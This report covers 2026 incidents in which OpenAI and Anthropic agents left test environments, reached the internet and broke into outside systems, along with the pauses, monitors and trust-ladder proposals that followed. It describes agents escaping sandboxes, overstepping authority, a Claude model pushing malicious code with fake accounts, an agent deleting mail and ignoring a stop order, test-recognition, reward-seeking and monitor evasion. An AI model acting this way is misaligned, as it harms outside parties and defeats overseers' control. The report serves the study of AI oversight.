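- separation from critical systems, and of test environments from daily operations;
- backup plans for carrying on if the bank has to shut an agent down.

A time limit would counter the trend in Anthropic's study, where the longest runs nearly doubled in length. Whatever has gone wrong, it limits how much an agent can do before someone checks, just as a firm-wide cap would have limited the trading at Knight Capital. *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own* (Gil, 2026) reports that the banks are also considering "kill switches" to disconnect a faulty agent, and ways to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. A kill switch is less dependable than a time limit if a person has to notice the fault and decide to use it, since people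 can be slow to act, as at Knight, where staff watched unwanted positions build up for 45 minutes.

Reuters relied on unnamed sources and gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how many agents lost authority or how much they lost. The July break-in added to existing pressure. The Daily Record (2026) had reported in June that supervisors were already asking banks about human oversight, kill switches, and who had the authority to intervene.

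One of Reuters' sources said the break-in made banks more hesitant to adopt the newest models. But a bank can restrict an agent's access without giving up the agent. JPMorganChase argues that an agent that can only read needs light safeguards, while one that handles untrusted material, sees sensitive data and can act outside the bank needs much stronger ones. By that standard, a bank could remove one of those three abilities and keep using the agent.

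Banks have less control over the agents their customers use. Many already block outside agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. In November 2026, Wells Fargo changed its customer agreement to treat any transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended, unless the law requires otherwise. A customer who lets an agent pay bills may therefore have to pay for its mistakes.

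## Laboratories that withdrew access from their own AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that later led several US banks to restrict their own agents. OpenAI stopped the tests, paused some of its training, and locked away the model mainly responsible. Anthropic then searched its records, found that Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems, and paused some of its tests and training. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted most of this work and OpenAI some of it, each under conditions it had set itself. In October, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves.

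### The restart that came too early

OpenAI had already stopped and restarted its tests once that month. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared software service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed, but the leaders who dealt with the trouble in July did not understand how significant this was. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were misusing the same service. OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

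The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI detected this only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and connected the two events the following day.

The restart on 7 July in effect required engineers to repair a fault, and they did. But the repair closed some routes without changing what made the agents look for them. OpenAI later found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions. Unlike a faulty track circuit, an agent that has broken out can look for another way out after a repair. The repair is therefore weak evidence that the agent will stay in, unless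 it has also stopped trying or someone is sure to notice when it tries.

### What OpenAI stopped

| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|
| From 19 July | The evaluation that led to the break-in | Still disabled in late August |
| Late July | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Case by case, with stronger isolation and monitoring |
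| 23 to 29 July | All use of the internal research model mainly responsible, and its close relatives | None published; OpenAI moved the model to restricted storage |
| Two weeks, reported on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
| On hold in late August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | "More evidence of alignment" from smaller runs |

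In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and receives a reward for good results. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI did not publish how much evidence of alignment the largest run would need, and by early December it had apparently not announced whether the run had started.

The break-in was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra, a model since released, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. In mid-August, OpenAI had yet to move many Astra training runs and tests to more secure systems, and was moving its safety research first.

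For the July evaluation, OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it left out safeguards that it uses in its products, including filters that block hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. In early experiments after the incident, adding its products' software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during such a test. A model's good record in products with these safeguards was therefore poor evidence that it was safe to test without them, much as miles driven by Teslas under human supervision are poor evidence about the company's robotaxis.

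### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI monitors its agents partly by having other models read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Before July, this monitoring covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its most advanced training runs, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

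Small detectors continuously monitor the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which also examine what the agent did. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but under the new rule staff need a reason to let a test continue. The regulators that grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA seem to have applied the same standard, requiring a reason to keep the aircraft flying.

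The two half-hours could add up to an hour, longer than Knight Capital took to lose over $460 million but far shorter than the 11 days between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. The rule also relies on people to act on an alert. OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

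OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the system by studying that incident, so this result doesn't show how well it would detect a different one.

Monitoring also costs roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. A laboratory with a fixed supply would have to cut the monitored work by

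1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%

or about a sixth. It will therefore have a continuing reason to narrow the rule once the memory of the incident fades.

### What Anthropic paused

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, in three incidents, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. As at OpenAI, the models were running without the usual product safeguards.

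Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company put in place before restarting each group. An RL environment is a set of training tasks with their tools and scoring.

| What Anthropic paused | What it put in place | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cybersecurity evaluations | A live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person; a search of recent records for escapes; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
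| Outside partners' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Required practices for isolation, instructions and live monitoring | Running |
| Higher-risk RL environments | A similar monitor, adapted to avoid rewarding a model for evading it | Some still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor |

Partners must normally keep a test off the internet, verify this before each evaluation, and tell the model what is out of bounds. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, a condition that OpenAI's experience supports. The evaluation that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

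The figures from Anthropic's review also indicate how much clean testing it would take to show that the new conditions work. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below that would take

3 × 23,500 = 70,500

runs without another incident. This is feasible for a company that runs such tests many thousands of times. But the true requirement is higher, because four of the six bad runs came from a single test and were not independent. New models also keep replacing the ones that produced the record.

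The failures are also hard to count. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models also tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. The conditions for restarting the evaluations dealt mainly with isolation and monitoring, which would help even if the models behaved badly, and did not require Anthropic to show that the models had improved. When Anthropic later simulated the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

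Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the automatic approver in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents. But monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because they were misled by an argument in its reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. OpenAI's monitoring could have the same weakness where it depends on a model's written reasoning, although it also examines actions and internal activity.

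### The freeze in April

Anthropic had tried a pause with conditions for restarting in April, before the incidents. It froze changes to its RL environments for about a month because teams were producing them faster than its systems could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or ways to earn a reward by cheating, and reinstated each one only after it was repaired and passed a new review.

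Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could fail the same way, since staff can end an alert by judging it false. Anthropic has since tightened its criteria for dismissing a warning. The freeze did not cover evaluations, where the incidents occurred.

### The internet cut-off in October

By 10 October, Anthropic had cut live web access in all its internal evaluations, whether or not they concerned cybersecurity. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude had exploited server flaws, reused access tokens and sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic called the impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had also worked around website restrictions during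 the company's internal use, which ending web access in evaluations would not prevent.

The cut-off was to last until Anthropic could show that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. *Anthropic finally admitted the obvious* (claudenews, 2026), a short commentary on a report in The Verge, says that the company did not yet trust its monitoring to catch it reliably. By early December, Anthropic did not appear to have announced that live access had returned, or how much of this behaviour its monitoring would have to catch.

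The restriction makes the evaluations safer but less informative. Many of Anthropic's customers use agents on the live web, where a model might behave differently than it does offline.

### Who decided, and what outsiders saw

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a restart | The company, which in August was still clarifying who inside it decides | The company; its August account names no person or committee |
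| Published pass mark | None for the largest run | None for the return of internet access |
| Outside review of the incidents | Six days on site, mostly covering one week of events | Eight weeks at first, with the option to extend |

Under the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI already had in place, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations about safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. After the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

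The conditions that Anthropic set for its partners are the easiest for outsiders to check, because the list is public and each partner can see whether its own tests comply. The list would also apply to organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, where one of the summer's other incidents took place. Most of the remaining conditions concern systems inside the two companies. For example, only someone with access to OpenAI's records can confirm its claim that it monitors every evaluation with tools.

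Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly covers 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week.

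The week the reviewers examined began on the day the evaluations resumed, so it excluded the signs in May, the decision of 27 June, the repairs that preceded the restart, and everything OpenAI did after it detected the agents on 19 July. The reviewers learned a great deal about how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number that used the unauthorised message board at about 1,200. The reviewers did not assess whether OpenAI's new conditions for restarting were strict enough.

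Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader: it covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees, which raised questions about independence. That access could let METR check whether the monitors work as described, but it would not give METR the power to stop a restart.

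METR's earlier work for Anthropic was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's report from August. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

### Were the pauses too short?

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accuses the leading laboratories of paying lip service to a slowdown while continuing to train and release models. In *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, an online discussion, one commenter points out that OpenAI paused only some of its training, and for only two weeks. Another suspects that the company used safety as an excuse for a slowdown it needed for financial reasons. This is speculation,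 but outsiders have little information to rule it out.

OpenAI says the new safeguards brought significant costs and delays to its research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in August that the company was also delaying Astra's release. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments to allow time to install live monitoring and strengthen isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Anthropic also says that an industry-wide slowdown would require coordination between companies and governments, and that outsiders should be able to verify it.

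The complaint that the companies judged themselves is more serious than the complaint that the pauses were too short. Two weeks may be enough to install a monitor, and a longer pause would add little if the company only waited. But each company bore the cost of its own pause and also decided when to end it. In early July, OpenAI had restarted its evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal system, without needing an outside body's approval. Washington's Metro, by contrast, needed its regulator's agreement before it could extend automatic driving to another line.

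The outside review was voluntary, and Platformer points out that the law did not require OpenAI to publish so much detail. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the break-in.

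## Whether step-by-step trust suits AI agents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own conditions for restarting their agents, mostly after something had gone wrong. Other researchers have proposed setting such conditions in advance, as a trust ladder for AI agents. Most of these proposals are untested, and they rest on assumptions that fit AI agents less well than autopilots or metro trains, especially the assumption that a system behaves the same way at work as in a test. But people can rerun, inspect and undo much of what an agent does, so the early steps take little effort and carry little risk.

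### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the user:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
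| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when the consequences could be serious |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can shut it down in an emergency |

The developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and a more capable agent need not get a higher level. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Their scheme does not specify what evidence should move an agent up or down a level.

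Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose that a company first rate what an agent can do and then decide separately what to allow. The decision depends partly on whether people can undo the agent's actions. A change to a program's source code is usually easy to reverse, while a command to a chemical plant may not be. The team applied the method to a data-engineering agent already in use at ExxonMobil, where they work, and permitted it to do less than it was capable of. The example shows that a company can use the method, but not that the method prevents accidents.

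### Rules for promotion and demotion

Other proposals grant authority one skill at a time. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a scheme in which a sales agent might assess new customers on its own but only draft contract terms. Each skill has one of four levels: the agent drafts without acting, acts after approval, acts while a person checks a sample of its work, or acts freely and faces a later audit. Only a person can raise a level. A simple program that the agent can't edit may lower it after a serious decline in performance.

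Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give a more exact promotion rule. Once a skill is past the observation stage, it moves up only if:

- people corrected a smaller share of its latest batch of outputs than of the batch three earlier;
- that share is below a fixed limit;
- enough of the outputs pass an automatic quality check, if a reliable one exists;
- a person authorises the promotion.

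Demotion is automatic if people start correcting too many outputs, or if the agent's work becomes too unlike what it has handled before.

As written, the rule would never promote a skill that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate could not fall. That is easy to repair. A harder problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused just 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers were equally inattentive, and one in 20 of an agent's outputs were wrong, the correction rate would be

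0.05 × 0.136 ≈ 0.7%

and the agent would look excellent. Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors from time to time to see whether reviewers catch them.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an agent keep its authority only while the evidence justifying that authority still applies. For example, if a trading agent was tested in calm markets and prices start to swing violently, it might have to ask for approval or trade smaller amounts, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. It could regain its authority once evidence justified it.

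Nobody has yet shown that any of these rules identifies safe agents. Weber and Taneja's pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, measured only the quality of answers and did not test promotion or demotion. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topic changed, and a different way of producing answers restored it. In simulated trading scenarios, Shajari's software lowered and restored authority as designed. Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme is only a design, and they leave open how an agent's results should normally change its level.

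### The argument for a ladder

An agent's good record justifies giving it more authority if five premises hold:

1. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
2. It stays the same system from one step to the next.
3. It behaves the same way when people test it as when they trust it.
4. Its failures are limited in size and happen separately.
5. People can take its authority back before a failure does serious damage.

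Even if all five hold, the numbers can be discouraging. Suppose a shop's agent has handled 3,000 refunds without a serious mistake. By the rule of three, it may still fail once in 1,000 runs. If the shop then uses it 100,000 times a day, the evidence is consistent with up to

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 failures a day

Bringing that limit down to one a day would take 300,000 clean runs. A pilot program doing 100 runs a day would need more than eight years to complete them.

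Increasing the volume in steps shortens the wait. The shop could first move to 1,000 runs a day. If the agent really failed once in 1,000 runs, there would be a 95% chance of at least one failure within three days, and the shop could stop after one or two mistakes instead of a hundred. If it found no failures, it could move to 10,000 runs a day and reach a total of 300,000 in about a month. Aircraft and cars build up experience far more slowly. But the shop has to restart the count whenever it installs a new model, and the method works only if someone notices the failures.

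### How large the next step can be

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed confidence bootstrapping, the formal version of a trust ladder for self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* explains that the method calculates a minimum probability of safe operation over a limited future period, which grows as safe experience accumulates.

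A simple calculation of this kind shows how it works. Before the agent's record begins, an assessor has some confidence, θ, that the agent is free of the dangerous fault. If it does have the fault, it fails at an unknown rate q. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't know q, so she uses whichever value makes the result worst. A very high q is nearly ruled out by the clean record, and a very low q would do little harm, so the worst value lies in between. If she started 50% confident and the agent has completed 3,000 clean runs, the results are:

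| Next step | Minimum chance that it is free of failures |
|---|---|
| 3,000 runs | 83% |
| 30,000 runs | 60% |
| 300,000 runs | 52% |

The record therefore gives good support for a step of about the same length, but adds very little to her original 50% for a step a hundred times longer. Starting at 90% would raise the figure for the shorter step to 97%. If she had started with no confidence, the calculation would give no guarantee, however long the record.

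That starting confidence must come from outside the record. For an airliner it comes largely from engineering analysis, but engineers have no comparable way to show that an AI model is free of a dangerous tendency. The calculation also assumes that the agent and its tasks do not change, that the runs are independent, and that someone would notice any failure.

### Whether past behaviour predicts future behaviour

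A track record can only predict the kind of behaviour it measures. Companies usually want to know whether an agent finished its task, but an agent can finish a task and exceed its authority along the way. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 test tasks built from 44 real cases of this. In one case, a user let an agent consult an online forum about a programming error, and the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

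In a test of four models in 24 configurations, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the configuration. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, among runs in which the agent completed its task. An organization that gave agents more authority for completing tasks would therefore learn almost nothing about whether they stayed within their limits.

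Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks around situations that had tempted agents before, so the 19.2% is not an everyday failure rate. Each task also had a five-minute limit, and the count covered only the violations listed in advance for that task. In one respect, the result is encouraging for step-by-step trust. A trial of 20 such tasks would almost certainly expose an agent that overstepped this often, because it would have only a 1.4% chance of getting through them without a violation.

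An agent's clean record may also include failures that nobody looked for. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) analysed 45 real sessions with coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit. Of the 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing code, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark. Counting such work as successful would credit the agent with a longer record of success than the evidence supports.

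### Whether it stays the same system

Engineers can sometimes carry evidence from one version of a system to the next. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain in enough detail how they work.

Recent results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much versions can differ. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations. They counted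 how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Anthropic model | Rate | OpenAI model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

GPT-5.5's clean record would have been a poor guide for a company deciding whether to trust the two later models. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, the model's reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet.

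The same model can behave differently in different software frameworks, which supply an agent's tools and standing instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three frameworks. It exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Statisticians have ways to keep some of the old record after an update, but one of them assumes the new version is better. The rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason to test that assumption each time. Moving an updated agent down a level until it has a new record would be safer, and this need not take long because agents can complete thousands of runs quickly.

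### Whether it behaves the same way when trusted

An agent that behaves well in testing may behave differently in real use because the work is different. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had told an agent to suggest which emails to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent began deleting mail without her approval, apparently because it had lost her instruction while condensing the contents to fit its working memory.

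A longer trial on the small inbox would not have revealed this problem. A trial on a copy of the real one might have.

Asking an agent what it would do is also a poor test. Järviniemi and colleagues used a simulation to return Mythos 5 to the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to its notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked about the attack directly, the model increasingly answered that it would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let the model carry on with its task, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

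Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they were also more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of the simulated scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

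Training can make this problem worse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from earlier and later in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and others that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

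| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer's wishes and one that seeks a high score behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them, however many are run. The two may behave differently once nobody is grading. The study doesn't show that models on sale do this, because both versions lacked safety training, and Højmark and colleagues had deliberately changed what the models learned about the grader.

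People may also behave better when they know someone is scoring them, as Tesla's early FSD users did, but an autopilot cannot recognise a certification flight. This makes the third premise the weakest of the five for AI agents.

More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. The models could not reliably distinguish the test runs from real use, and the study found no confirmed sabotage. Testers would have to keep making such tests more realistic as models get better at detecting them.

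### Whether failures are limited and separate

A failure rate counts putting an email in the wrong folder the same as paying the wrong supplier. Zhang and colleagues found little sign that agents take more care when more is at stake. They compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would cause direct harm. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. A long record of harmless slips is therefore weak evidence that later slips will be harmless too.

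Failures may also happen at the same time, because every copy of an agent runs on the same model. If a supplier changes the layout of its invoices in a way that confuses the agent, every copy that reads one may make the same mistake that day. An average of 100 failures a day could mean 36,500 on one day and none for the rest of the year, and a trial of a few weeks would probably miss that day.

Dependence between runs can even make a long clean record less reassuring. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how confident an assessor should be when she suspects each test partly repeats the last. She would expect a perfect record from reliable software, but also from a weak set of tests that keeps checking the same thing. Under pessimistic assumptions, further clean tests can eventually reduce her confidence. This doesn't happen if she has some reason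 to believe the software is entirely free of faults, but such a reason is hard to find for AI models.

Varied tests and limits on the agent's access both reduce this problem. An hourly cap on the total value of refunds would limit the damage from a shared mistake, even if nobody predicted its cause. A firm-wide limit would have done the same at Knight Capital.

### Whether people can take authority back in time

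When Yue saw that her agent was deleting mail, she told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. She had the authority to revoke its permission but no quick way to do so.

Detecting a problem often takes longer than shutting the agent down. The AISI agents' unauthorised activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). UK AISI contained it about an hour after discovering it. At 100,000 runs a day and one failure in every 1,000 runs, the shop's agent would fail about four times in an hour, but 300 times in three days. Detecting problems sooner would therefore help far more than shutting the agent down faster.

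Automatic demotion avoids the delay of waiting for someone to decide to act, but it can still miss actions that the agent has already started. Shajari describes a trading order that waits in a queue after approval. If the agent's trading limit falls during the wait, the order may still go through under the old limit. His design gives each change of authority a new version number and checks that number again just before the order takes effect.

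No revocation can recall an email or a published password. For actions like these, authority has to be limited in advance.

### What agents make easier

AISI's replays would be impossible in aviation. Investigators can put another crew in a simulator, but they can't return the original crew to the same moment 25 times and change one sentence in their instructions. A company can rerun an AI agent's failure until it understands the cause, then test a fix.

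Companies can also search large records of an agent's past work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records, which the company ran after a narrower search had missed an incident. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. But complete logs can create a security risk because they may contain passwords or access keys. Khan and Kumar found strings that looked like these in the records of 16 of their 45 sessions.

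Large-scale testing is the best way to address rare accidents. A company might run 300,000 simulated refunds before a release, and again after each update. This helps much less if the agent can recognise tests, because extra runs show only how it behaves when tested. Checks on a random sample of its real work would be better evidence.

Most of what agents do is also reversible. In Anthropic's study of its customers' agents, only about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A company can let an agent edit a copy of a document or draft a payment, and learn from the agent's mistakes with little harm. The first airlines to use automatic landing could not learn this way. But a good record on drafts provides less evidence about payments that go out immediately, since the agent may meet new situations and nobody corrects its mistakes first.

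Agents that ask for guidance may suit a middle step. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the framework and the type of task. This doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate, and 14% is still high. If agents asked much more often, users might start to approve everything, as many did with Claude Code.

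### Authority that people could not take back

Anthropic has adopted the reasoning behind a trust ladder for its own models. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic wrote there that it expects to let AI do more on its own as trust in AI's values and behaviour improves. It described giving AI irrevocable power over high-stakes matters as a much larger step that it would rather avoid taking now.

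In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

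Extending trust step by step can justify handing over a task like driving, because people can watch the results and take the task back. It can't justify a permanent transfer of power, because the case for each step depends on being able to reverse it. Authority can also become hard to take back without anyone deciding to make it permanent, as happened in stock markets after most of the floor traders had left.
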